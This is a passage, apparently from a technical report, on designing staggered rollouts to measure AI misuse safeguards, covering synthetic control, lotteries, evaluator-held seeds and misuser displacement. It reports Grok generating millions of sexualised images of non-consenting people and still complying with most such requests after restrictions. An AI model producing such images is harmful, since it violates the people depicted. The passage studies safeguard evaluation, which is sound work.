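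With few deployments, the company can plan a small number of tests and divide the error rate among them. In the rollout with four waves, it could run a randomisation test in each of months 4, 5 and 6 and count a result as significant only if the p-value is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The overall chance of a false positive is then at most 5%. The first test has 220 possible assignments, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.0045, and a strong early effect could count as significant.

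## Choosing the rollout order: random draw, deliberate selection and the cost of delay

A company with only a dozen deployments might reasonably object to randomising the rollout order. Its analysts can see in the logs which regions resemble each other, and a random draw would not use this information.

### The case for choosing deliberately

*Randomization does not help much, comparability does* (2013) uses several simple mathematical models and finds that random allocation typically leaves considerable differences between groups in small and medium-sized samples. Abadie and Zhao object to lotteries among a few large units for the same reason. The company draws only once and may get a region very different from the rest. Sorting deployments into similar groups and drawing within each one doesn't help if only one deployment can be treated, because every group needs at least one treated member.

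Their alternative is to choose the treated deployments and the controls together, so that each set resembles the whole company:

$$\min_{w,v}\ \Big\|\bar X-\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_jX_j\Big\|^2+\Big\|\bar X-\sum_{j=1}^{J}v_jX_j\Big\|^2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the features of deployment $j$, such as its past misuse rates and the languages its users write in, and $\bar X$ is the average over all $J$ deployments. The weights $w$ apply to the treated deployments and $v$ to the controls. Each set of weights is non-negative and sums to one, no deployment can be both treated and a control, and the company can cap the number treated. The estimate is the $w$-weighted average of misuse minus the $v$-weighted average.

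For deployments A to D from the first example, with a cap of two, the design compares a weighted average of A and D (weights 0.75 and 0.25) with one of B and C (about 0.77 and 0.23). Both weighted averages match the average of all four deployments almost exactly in weeks 1 to 3. If the company treats A and D and the classifier cuts misuse by 40%, the estimate for week 4 is −14.8, compared with a true average effect of −14.7 over the four deployments. If a lottery had picked A and C instead, a plain difference in means would have given +10.5.

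The design depends on a factor model for misuse both without and with the safeguard:

$$Y_{jt}(0)=\delta_t+\theta_t'Z_j+\lambda_t'\mu_j+\epsilon_{jt},\qquad Y_{jt}(1)=\upsilon_t+\gamma_t'Z_j+\eta_t'\mu_j+\xi_{jt}$$

$Z_j$ contains a deployment's recorded traits and $\mu_j$ its hidden ones. Their coefficients change from week to week, and the last term is noise. Ordinary synthetic control needs only the first equation, because it estimates the effect in the deployment that was treated. Abadie and Zhao's method also needs the second, because the treated deployments must stand in for those that never get the safeguard. If a classifier works badly in Thai and no recorded trait captures language, a Thai region could match the company's average past misuse perfectly and still give a misleading estimate of the effect.

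If both blends match perfectly, the bias is at most

$$C\,F\,\sqrt{2\log(2J)}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T_E}},$$

where $F$ is the number of hidden traits, $\sigma$ the scale of the noise, $T_E$ the number of weeks used for matching, and $C$ a constant that depends on how strongly the hidden traits affect misuse. Four times as many weeks halve the bound. An imperfect match adds another term, which grows with the mismatch.

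Abadie and Zhao compared their design with random assignment on simulated data with 15 units, and on weekly sales from 45 Walmart stores, none of which received a treatment. The average simulated effect ranged from −13.6 to −2.5 across periods. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which for the Walmart data are percentages of average sales.

| Data | Units treated (at most) | Chosen by design | Random, difference in means | Random within groups | Random, five nearest neighbours |
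|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1 | 3.45 | 6.35 | 6.35 | 4.40 |
| Simulated | 3 | 1.49 | 3.91 | 2.75 | 2.66 |
| Simulated | 7 | 0.97 | 3.01 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Walmart | 1 | 5.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 8.2% |
| Walmart | 2 | 1.8% | 31.2% | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| Walmart | 5 | 1.2% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 4.3% |

The design performs best in every row, but much of its lead over difference in means comes from better matching after the treated stores are chosen. With one treated store, comparing a randomly drawn store with its five nearest neighbours closes more than 90% of the gap. None of the randomised alternatives uses synthetic control weights, so the comparison doesn't show how the design would perform against a lottery followed by MUSC. The data in the main simulations also come from the factor model that the design assumes, although Abadie and Zhao report similar results with a nonlinear model.

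*Synthetic Design* chooses treated units and weights jointly, and its tests separate the improvement due to the estimator from the improvement due to the choice of units. The tests use monthly unemployment rates for ten states at a time, with seven months of history and three months of an invented treatment. With three states treated, random assignment with difference in means gave an error of 1.21 percentage points. Switching to synthetic control while keeping random assignment cut the error by 20%, to 0.97, and choosing the states with an optimiser cut it by about a further 12%, to about 0.85. With seven states treated, the estimator reduced the error by 10% and the choice of states reduced it by 17 to 19%, probably because only three controls were left and it mattered more which three.

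*Synthetic Design* estimates the effect only in the units its optimiser picks for treatment, and one of its three versions tends to pick units that resemble each other, leaving a varied set of controls. A company that used that version might get an accurate estimate for three easily matched regions but learn little about an unusual region where most of the fraud happens. Abadie and Zhao's design is at least meant to represent every deployment.

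Deliberate selection has one practical advantage for testing. A lottery that picks one of 15 deployments can't give a p-value below 0.067. Abadie and Zhao instead leave some of the weeks before the rollout out of the matching, and check whether the gaps between the two blends are larger after the start date than in those weeks. The test detected the simulated effects 67% of the time with one treated unit out of 15, and 92% of the time with three. In its exact form, the test also assumes that the shared shocks could have come in any order, which Abadie and Zhao call a strong restriction. A jailbreak that reached only the treated region after the start date would look like an effect of the safeguard.

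### What the lottery protects against

Suppose a jailbreak in A's main language raises A's misuse rate by 20 in week 4 and the classifier has no effect. The matched comparison of A and D with B and C then shows an increase of about 15, because A has three quarters of the weight. No feature in the logs predicted the jailbreak. Such a shock could also occur under a lottery, but it would be as likely to make the safeguard look good as bad.

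Managers who choose the order by hand create a more predictable error. Suppose four regions usually have 20 cases per 100,000 requests, but one is temporarily at 30 because of a trick that will soon stop working. Managers would probably send the new classifier there first. Misuse then falls back to 20, and the difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of 10 even if the classifier is useless. With a lottery in which each region is equally likely to be drawn, the error is −10 if that region goes first and +3.3 if any other does, which averages zero.

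A published formula would stop managers from picking the region with the spike, but the team would still decide which features to match, which weeks to use and how many deployments to treat. Often the team could also swap the treated and control sets without worsening the fit, so someone who suspects that misuse is about to fall in B and C could treat those two instead of A and D.

Theory gives some support to both random draw and deliberate selection. *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (2020) argues that a researcher who can put probabilities on how outcomes will behave can minimise squared error without randomising. But it also describes relying on such probabilities as unappealing in an experiment, where randomising could allow correct inference without assumptions. *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* (2013) finds that complete randomisation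 has the lowest worst-case variance when nothing is known about how the recorded features relate to outcomes.

Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, model someone who cares about both expected performance and guarantees against being badly wrong. They find that randomising is optimal when the sample is large and robustness is important. A company with 12 deployments has too small a sample to meet the first condition, which favours Abadie and Zhao's approach. *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* (2019) explains in its review of this work that a decision-maker with no one else to convince would pick the assignment that looks most balanced, while one who faces a sceptical audience would randomise at least partly. A safety team that wants a quick internal estimate has no one else to convince, but a company that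 tells a regulator its own safeguard works faces a sceptical audience.

Abadie and Zhao's objection also concerns experiments that can treat only a few units, whereas a staggered rollout eventually treats every deployment. By the second or third wave, enough deployments have been treated to make a random draw less risky, and the company can use what it knows to improve the draw.

### Lotteries within groups

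One way to do this is to sort similar deployments into groups and draw within each. A and C have the highest past misuse rates of the four, and B and D the lowest. If the company treats one of each pair, it can never end up comparing the two high-misuse regions with the two low-misuse ones. For difference in means in week 4, the possible errors are:

| Deployments treated | Error | Possible if any two can be drawn | Possible if one is drawn from each pair |
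|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | +31.5 | Yes | No |
| A and D | −16.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | +16.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B and D | −31.5 | Yes | No |
| C and D | −1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The errors average zero either way, but drawing within pairs lowers the root-mean-square error from 20.5 to 11.7. It also leaves four possible assignments instead of six, so the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.17 to 0.25.

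This drawback matters less with more deployments. Suppose 12 deployments fall into three language groups of four, and each monthly wave takes one from each group. The number of possible orders drops from 369,600 to 13,824, which is still plenty. The first wave has 64 possible line-ups, so a test in the first month could reach a p-value as low as 0.016. The analyst has to use only those 64 line-ups in the randomisation test and in the weight matrix for MUSC. Abadie and Zhao similarly suggest treating at least one unit in each cluster, but they choose the treated units by optimisation.

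Rerandomisation is a looser method in which the company draws several orders, say ten, and keeps the most balanced one. Banerjee and colleagues find that this weakens the guarantees against bad outcomes only very slowly as the number of draws grows. They also advise aiming for a fixed quantile of balance, such as the best tenth of orders, rather than a fixed target. A company that keeps drawing until the groups differ by less than some amount may find that only two or three orders qualify. Rerandomising can also make some deployments more likely than others to go first, so the analyst should estimate the actual probabilities by simulating the whole procedure.

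At the far end of this scale, the company could use Abadie and Zhao's design to form the two sets and toss a coin to decide which gets the safeguard. In the example with the jailbreak in A, the error would be about +15 if the company treated A and D and −15 if it treated B and C. The error averages zero, so the estimate of the effect in the treated set is unbiased. But the estimate is off by about 15 every time, and with only two possible assignments the p-value can't be below 0.5. *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* finds that a coin toss between two fixed groups is the best design for the worst case only under special conditions.

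### Known but unequal chances

The lottery doesn't have to give every deployment the same chance. Bottmer and colleagues show that if deployment $i$ is drawn with probability $p_i$, the estimator is unbiased for every possible set of misuse rates exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,M_{ij}=0\quad\text{for every } j \text{, including the intercepts.}$$

This is MUSC's balance condition, with each draw now counted by its probability. A company can meet it by changing the weights, as MUSC does, or by keeping the weights of standard synthetic control and adjusting the chances to fit them. In the three-deployment example, B was biasing the result because it served as a control too often. Doubling its chance of being treated relative to A and C removes the bias:

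| Deployment drawn | Probability | Error, standard synthetic control | Probability × error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | −5 | −1.25 |
| B | 1/2 | +3 | +1.50 |
| C | 1/4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0 |

B's column in the weight matrix now gives −¼ + ½ − ¼ = 0, so the errors would cancel whatever had happened to B's misuse rate. The root-mean-square error barely changes, from 3.4 to 3.3.

Bottmer and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist for every set of standard synthetic control weights without an intercept. They are highest for deployments that contribute a lot to the synthetic controls of other high-probability deployments. Network researchers call this score eigenvector centrality. A region that never serves as a donor gets a probability of zero, which would be a problem if the company most wanted to study that region.

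Unequal chances also change the average that the lottery estimates. If a classifier prevents 1 case in A, 4 in B and 1 in C, the plain average is 2, but estimates from this lottery average 2.5 because half the draws pick B. Reweighting the results would recover the plain average but add noise.

A company could instead set the chances by risk, so that dangerous regions tend to go first, and then fit balanced weights to those chances. If the lottery picks only one deployment, the condition above caps each deployment's chance of being picked at 50%. A deployment can be a donor only when the lottery picks another one, and its donor weight is at most 1 in any draw. A deployment with a 60% chance of being treated can therefore serve as a control at most 40% of the time, and no ordinary donor weights can make up the difference.

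Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, study a similar compromise for public services such as housing. Applicants with higher assessed need have a better chance of entering the top-priority queue, but chance still plays a part, so the effect of the service can be estimated. In one version of the design, the cost in precision depends on the average of

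$$\frac1\pi+\frac1{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is a person's chance of getting the service. This is 4 for a chance of 50%, 6.25 for 80% and 21 for 95%. Giving high-need people much better odds is fairly cheap, while making their treatment almost certain is expensive. Using records of 2,317 people eligible for a US county's housing programme, with simulated outcomes, Lee and colleagues found that their lotteries could target need well with only a modest loss of precision compared with a uniform lottery. The method needs many people and assumes that it doesn't matter when someone gets the service, only whether they do. For 12 regions it supports the idea of tilting the odds but can't supply the numbers.

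### How fast the rollout should grow

The company also has to decide how many deployments get the safeguard on each date. An early version of *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) covers the case where a treatment works at once and its effect doesn't build up. The estimate is then most precise when the treated share rises linearly, reaching $(2t-1)/2T$ in period $t$ of $T$. With 12 deployments and six monthly periods, the total number with the safeguard would be 1 in the first month, then 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

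*Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that, when effects accumulate, few units enter at first, then many, then few again. A small first wave also makes engineering sense because a faulty classifier will inconvenience fewer people.

These schedules maximise precision without accounting for the harm done while deployments wait. Under the straight-line schedule, the average deployment spends three of the six months unprotected. Xiong and colleagues also propose an adaptive version, in which the experimenter decides after each period whether to continue and whom to treat next. In realistic settings, their methods cut the opportunity cost of the experiment by more than 50% compared with fixed designs. For a safeguard, the opportunity cost is mostly the misuse it could have prevented, so it is very valuable to end the delay once the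 answer is clear.

### Is it wrong to delay a safeguard at random?

The ethical objection to a staggered rollout can be set out as an argument:

1. The safeguard prevents harm wherever it is on.
2. A staggered rollout leaves it off in some deployments for weeks when it could have been on.
3. People therefore suffer harm that the company could have prevented.
4. A company should not let people suffer preventable harm in order to learn something.
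5. So it is wrong to delay a safeguard at random.

The second premise is false if the company couldn't have launched everywhere at once. A usage policy may need human reviewers who speak the local language, and a company may be able to train only enough of them for three regions a month. Some regions then have to wait whatever the order, so drawing lots adds nothing to the total delay. Lee and colleagues work with programmes of this kind, where places become available gradually. Limited capacity is a weak reason to delay a classifier that engineers can enable in every region on the same afternoon. The company should be able to show that the rollout is no slower than it would have been without the study.

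Even when a company can't add a safeguard everywhere at once, a random order can let through more harmful answers than one that puts high-risk regions first. Suppose three of 12 regions each have 100 harmful answers a week, the other nine have 20 each, and the safeguard would stop 60% of them. The company can add three regions every four weeks. If it starts with the three high-risk regions, 864 preventable harmful answers get through before the last wave starts. If it draws the order of all 12 at random, the average is 1,728. The company can avoid this extra harm by treating the high-risk regions first and randomising only the other nine, but it then has no randomised evidence about the regions where most of the misuse happens. It can get some of that evidence by including all 12 regions in the draw and giving the high-risk ones a better chance of going early.

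The first premise is also open to doubt, because safeguards can do harm. In a region with 10 million requests a week, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05% of them turns away 5,000 harmless requests. If it also stops 1,200 harmful answers, it is worth using when those answers would help with ransomware, but possibly not when they would help with spam. Medical researchers defend randomised trials on similar grounds when experts disagree about which treatment is better. But a company that has already decided to launch everywhere presumably thinks the safeguard does more good than harm, so it can't justify the delay by claiming not to know.

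The fourth premise would rule out most medical trials that withhold a promising drug. Knowledge has value for the people who come later, and a company that finds out its classifier is useless can replace it. But unlike patients in a trial, the victims of a phishing campaign haven't agreed to take part, and many of them live outside the region whose start date was delayed. The company can't ask for their consent, and announcing which regions are unprotected would help the attackers. This makes the objection stronger for safeguards than for drugs, and suggests that any deliberate delay should be short and limited to misuse whose damage is small or can be repaired.

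Random rollout dates are easiest to defend when the company is relaxing a safeguard. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions, a staggered rollout would have left the stricter version on in the deployments that were waiting. The delay would have harmed students and doctors with legitimate questions. Any extra misuse would have started in a few deployments, where auditors could have looked for it before the change went further.

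If a safeguard protects against misuse that could kill large numbers of people, a company should switch it on everywhere as soon as it can and test it by red-teaming, rather than delay it for a study. Consider an attack that would happen once in ten years and kill 10,000 people, and a safeguard that would stop it half the time. If the average deployment waits six weeks for the safeguard, and attacks are equally likely to come from any deployment, the delay would lead to about 58 expected deaths. Researchers would learn almost nothing from the study, because such attacks are too rare to count.

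### Who should hold the seed and the analysis plan

A computer lottery starts from a seed, a number that determines every draw. If the safety team picks the seed, it can try 20 seeds and keep the order that sends the classifier first to regions where misuse is already falling. Athey and Imbens show that random dates can leave no trace in the data, so nobody could detect this from the logs afterwards.

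Publishing the seed in advance would solve that problem and create another, since anyone could then work out the schedule, including misusers. An outside evaluator can help with both:

1. The company files the list of deployments, their chances, the program and the analysis plan with the evaluator.
2. The evaluator picks a long secret number and publishes its hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the number but would expose any later change to it.
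3. On a date announced beforehand, the program combines the secret number with a public random one, such as the result of a national lottery, to make the seed.
4. The evaluator tells the engineers each start date shortly before it arrives.
5. After the last wave, the evaluator publishes the secret number, and anyone can run the program again to check the order.

Neither the company nor the evaluator can control the result of the draw, because the company doesn't know the secret number and the evaluator chose it before the public number existed.

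Evaluators who work inside an AI company, with access like that of its staff, are well placed for this job because they can compare the drawn dates with the dates when the safeguard went live, and can watch the misuse audits without taking customers' data out of the company. They shouldn't have helped to build the safeguard. The company also shouldn't be able to stop them from reporting that a draw took place or that the result was disappointing, because otherwise it could hold several draws and announce only the successful one.

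The analysis plan should fix the definition of misuse, the estimator with its full weight matrix, the average to report and the dates of any early tests. The plan matters just as much if the company chooses the rollout order with Abadie and Zhao's formula. An outsider can check that the formula gives the published order, but can't tell how many sets of features the team tried first unless the team filed its choice of features beforehand.

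The plan also needs an emergency rule. If a dangerous jailbreak appears in a region still waiting for the safeguard, the safety team must be able to switch it on at once, without asking the evaluator. The evaluator then records the time and the reason, and the analyst keeps the region in the group the lottery assigned it to.

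## Misusers who move, wait or adapt

A lottery stops managers from choosing when each deployment gets a safeguard, but it can't control how misusers respond. All the unbiasedness results so far assume that a safeguard in one deployment doesn't change misuse in another. This assumption fails if there is displacement, meaning that misusers move to an unprotected deployment. The results also assume that there is no anticipation, meaning that nobody changes their behaviour before the start date because they expect the safeguard.

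### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose a company has five deployments with equal traffic and 200 cases of misuse a week in each. The lottery picks deployment A, and the safeguard removes 100 cases there. People give up on 40 and move the other 60 to the other four deployments, 15 to each. A now has 100 cases and the others have 215 each, so the estimated effect is 100 − 215 = −115, although the true net reduction is 40.

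More generally, suppose the safeguard removes $R$ cases from one of $N$ equal deployments and a share $d$ of them moves to the others. Then

$$\text{estimate}=-R\Big(1+\frac{d}{N-1}\Big),\qquad \text{net effect}=-R(1-d).$$

If all 100 cases moved, the estimate would be −125 even though the safeguard had prevented nothing. Averaging over the lottery's possible outcomes doesn't remove this error, because it is the same whichever deployment the lottery picks.

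Synthetic control can make the problem worse, because the best donor for a Spanish-speaking region is often another Spanish-speaking region, which is also where its misusers are most likely to go. If all 60 cases move to B and B has all the donor weight, the estimate is 100 − 260 = −160.

A randomisation test is still valid for the hypothesis that the safeguard has no effect at all, because a safeguard with no effect wouldn't displace any misusers. But displacement alone could produce a small p-value, so a small p-value isn't evidence that total misuse fell.

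If the 60 cases move to another company's model, the other four deployments stay at 200 and the estimate is −100. That is correct for the company's own platform, but worldwide misuse has fallen by only 40. The company can't see this difference in its own logs. A company that wants to know whether its own model still helps criminals needs the change on its platform (−100), while a government that wants fewer victims needs the change in worldwide misuse (−40).

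In a staggered rollout, the distortion grows over time because displaced misusers have fewer unprotected deployments to move to, so more of them end up in each one. The table assumes that each protected deployment loses 100 cases and that 60 of them move to deployments not yet protected.

| Deployments with the safeguard | Cases in each protected deployment | Cases in each unprotected one | Estimated effect | Net effect per protected deployment |
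|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 215 | −115 | −40 |
| 2 | 100 | 240 | −140 | −40 |
| 3 | 100 | 290 | −190 | −40 |
| 4 | 100 | 440 | −340 | −40 |

An analyst who ignored displacement would conclude that the safeguard had become three times as effective during the rollout. Once all five deployments have it, the company's total could fall by 500, or 100 per deployment, but the worldwide fall in misuse would depend on how many people found another provider.

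### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in one of its products and left others more open. Its chatbot, Grok, has a public account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photo and it would post the result publicly. Grok also has an app and website, where people can make images in private.

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photos, mostly women. The requests multiplied after X introduced one-click image editing and Elon Musk, who runs both X and the company behind Grok, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports 4.4 million Grok images on X in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, based on data from an analytics company.

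Three other counts cover roughly the same period. They come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and the researcher Genevieve Oh, whose figures appear in Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | Images covered | Sexualised share |
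|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 4.4 million | At least 41%, women only (1.8 million) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 4.6 million, from a sample of 20,000 | 65%, anyone (3.0 million, about 23,000 of them of children) |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Sample of 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh, in Nolan | 24 hours in early January | All images posted by the account | 85% (about 6,700 an hour) |

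The shares differ partly because they are based on different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, counted swimwear as sexualised and didn't assess whether the people pictured had consented.

On 9 January, X began letting only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still made images without a subscription. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also said it would block all users from generating such images on X in places where they are illegal, which TechSpot reported included the UK.

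The next day, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on the separate app and website (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

The only before-and-after comparison comes from AI Forensics, which found that the share of the Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to almost all. If verified users had kept making images at the same pace and nobody had subscribed to regain access, the total would have fallen by 78%, and the number showing people in minimal attire by about 96%. But AI Forensics gives only shares, so the actual fall could have been larger or smaller. Some of it might also have happened anyway as the craze faded.

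Evidence from Grok's other products is much more limited. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than the images on X. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked the chatbot for sexualised images of people who hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua's summary. In June, Bell (2026) reported in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* that explicit uses made up "well over half" of traffic. Legal action continued in November, when Virginia and Oregon sued, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*.

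Displacement would have been easy in this case, because anyone blocked on X could open a free app from the same company and get more explicit results. None of these figures compares the app or website before and after the restrictions, so they don't show how many people did so. Explicit uses may have dominated the app's traffic long before January. The reporters tested what Grok would do when asked and didn't measure how often people asked.

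Movement to other companies' tools is just as uncertain. Oh found that the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. If 1% of Grok's hourly output had moved to a site of that size, the site's output would have nearly doubled, so a second count after the restrictions could have detected even slight displacement. The harm may also have fallen even if the number of images didn't, since an image made privately in an app doesn't automatically appear under the victim's post. xAI could have answered most of these questions by counting sexualised images in each product every day.

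### People who switch sites

US state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages provide better evidence of displacement, because states adopted them at different times. Pornhub, the largest site that complied, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from almost every other state with such a law. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used a version of synthetic control to compare Google searches in states with and without age-verification laws. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), also found that searches for "porn" rose by 4.3%.

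These percentages don't measure how much of Pornhub's lost traffic went to XVideos. Google scales searches for each term to that term's own peak, so a rise in one can't be subtracted from a fall in another. Searches are also only a proxy for visits, though the two were strongly correlated for both sites (0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos). Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell.

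In the preprint, 55% of the three-month increase in searches for VPNs came in the first month, compared with 38% for XVideos. People need to search for a VPN only once and can then use it for years, so a fading rise in searches doesn't mean that people have stopped evading the law.

VPNs also distort the data. A Texan who connects through California may appear in California's figures, which makes the fall in Texas look too large and raises the rate in a donor state. An AI company that assigns requests to regions by IP address has the same problem. Using the country on the payment card would help with people who pay with their own cards.

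Closing a site can also send its users elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines the shutdown of MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake pornography site. It closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent. The researchers compared deepfake forums on three other websites with a weighted average of each site's ordinary pornography forums.

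| Site and forum | Extra posts per week | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

On Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" and "Celebrities" didn't change significantly. Overall, the results suggest that the law and the shutdown didn't suppress deepfakes on these sites.

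They are weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved there. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Some of the growth probably came from better and cheaper image generators, which would have increased deepfake posts even without a shutdown and had less effect on the ordinary forums used as donors.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe the wider evidence on deplatforming as mixed. Some studies found that bans reduced activity and toxicity on the original platform, while others found that users moved and stayed active elsewhere. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community.

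The share of misuse that an AI safeguard pushes elsewhere will depend on what else is available. People who want pornography can find a substitute in seconds. Someone who needs a frontier model to write an exploit may have only a few alternatives, and those may have similar safeguards.

### Designs that allow for displacement

One remedy is to group deployments that share users and give each group a single start date. If misusers in Mexico tend to move to the Argentine service, the company introduces the safeguard in both at once. It can find these links by searching old logs for accounts, payment cards or devices that appear in both places. This misses people who hide these links, and they may be the ones most likely to move.

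Grouping leaves fewer units to randomise. If 12 deployments become four groups of three, the number of possible rollout orders drops from 369,600 to 24. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.042 for the whole rollout and 0.25 after the first wave. Grouping products as well as regions would reduce the number of units further, because a company whose app and website share most of their users might have only one group per country.

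Another remedy is to vary the share of deployments that get the safeguard. Suppose the company has three similar groups of five deployments, and people move only within their group. The company draws lots to decide which group has no protected deployments, which has one and which has three. With the numbers from the earlier example, each unprotected deployment has 200 cases in the first group, 215 in the second and 290 in the third. The first group shows how much misuse there would have been without any safeguard. In the second group, four unprotected deployments have 15 extra cases each, so 60 cases have moved. In the third, two unprotected deployments have 90 extra cases each, so 180 have moved, which is also 60 for each protected deployment.

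This design measures displacement directly, but it needs many deployments and leaves one group unprotected throughout. Three groups can also be assigned the shares in only six ways, so chance differences between groups could easily hide displacement or be mistaken for it. A company could get more data by instead varying the share of accounts covered in each region, with none in some regions, 10% in others and 90% in the rest, though it would still need enough regions to compare.

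If the company can't change the design, it can adjust the estimate, most simply by dropping any donor that displaced misusers might have reached. But that donor may be the best match for the treated deployment. Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep affected donors and remove the contamination afterwards. Their method uses data from before the start date to build a synthetic control for the treated deployment and one for each donor that might be affected. It then solves for all the effects at once.

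With one affected donor, B, let $\hat\theta$ be the ordinary estimate for the treated deployment A and $\hat\gamma$ the ordinary estimate for B. If A's synthetic control gives B a weight of $w$, and B's gives A a weight of $l$, the corrected effects are

$$\hat\theta^{*}=\frac{\hat\theta+w\hat\gamma}{1-wl},\qquad \hat\gamma^{*}=\frac{\hat\gamma+l\hat\theta}{1-wl}.$$

Suppose all 60 displaced cases move from A to B, so A has 100, B has 260 and the other three deployments stay at 200. Both $w$ and $l$ are 0.5, and the remaining weight goes to the unaffected deployments. The ordinary estimates are

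$$\hat\theta=100-(0.5\times260+0.5\times200)=-130,\qquad \hat\gamma=260-(0.5\times100+0.5\times200)=+110.$$

The corrected effects are (−130 + 55)/0.75 = −100 for A and (110 − 65)/0.75 = +60 for B. Adding them gives the true net effect of −40.

The correction removes the contamination exactly, but it can magnify errors from poor matches. If both synthetic controls are off by 5 in the same direction, the corrected effect for A is off by 10 when $w$ and $l$ are both 0.5, and by 50 when they are both 0.9. For such cases, Di Stefano and Mellace suggest building B's synthetic control only from unaffected deployments, which avoids dividing by a small number but may worsen B's match.

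Their main example is the effect of German reunification on West Germany's economy. Austria had a weight of 0.42 in the synthetic West Germany, and reunification may have affected it too. Dropping Austria gave estimates that were on average about 42% more negative than the corrected ones.

The method needs at least one donor that displacement can't have reached, and the analyst has to decide in advance which donors qualify. It can't be used in the original example, where the 60 cases spread over all four other deployments. The corrected weights also may not satisfy MUSC's balance condition, so the lottery no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate.

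None of these remedies can detect misuse that moves to another provider. To detect it, companies would have to pool their counts, perhaps through an outside evaluator, or track what people post on public forums, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did. A company can at least check how many blocked accounts become inactive, though it won't know whether their owners have given up or gone elsewhere.

### Reactions before the start date

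People who know that a safeguard is coming may rush to use the model while they can. Suppose a region has 200 harmful answers a week, and a classifier will cut this to 100. If people get 40 extra answers in the week before it starts, the region has 240 that week and 100 the next, while the donor regions stay at 200.

Comparing the change between those two weeks with the donors' change gives −140 harmful answers. Comparing only the second week with the donors gives −100, which is correct for that week but omits the rush. Over both weeks, the announcement and the classifier together prevented 60 harmful answers. Misusers may also leave early, which lowers misuse before the start date and makes the safeguard seem less effective.

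The usual check is backdating. The analyst sets the start of the treatment to a date before people could have reacted and fits the weights only to earlier data. In the example, backdating by a week recovers both the rise of 40 and the fall of 100. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used this check because posts on Website A began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Moving the start date to 16 March changed the average increase only slightly, from 737 to 763 posts a week. But 16 March was also a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act, so the researchers couldn't tell whether users were anticipating the US law or reacting to the British one.

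If a company announces that every region will get a classifier within six months, people in the waiting regions that serve as donors may also rush to misuse the model before it arrives. Their higher misuse makes the classifier look more effective in the regions that already have it, and backdating the intervention doesn't correct this bias. The age-verification laws gave people plenty of time to react. Louisiana's passed in June 2022 and took effect in January 2023, and anyone who switched sites in between would have lowered the baseline for measuring its effect.

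### Learning to get round the safeguard

Misusers also adapt after a safeguard starts, so its effect can change over time. Conger and colleagues found that after Grok's account stopped putting women in bikinis, it still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Adaptation can also affect the measurements. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro couldn't rule out that people on Website B had simply stopped using the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags.

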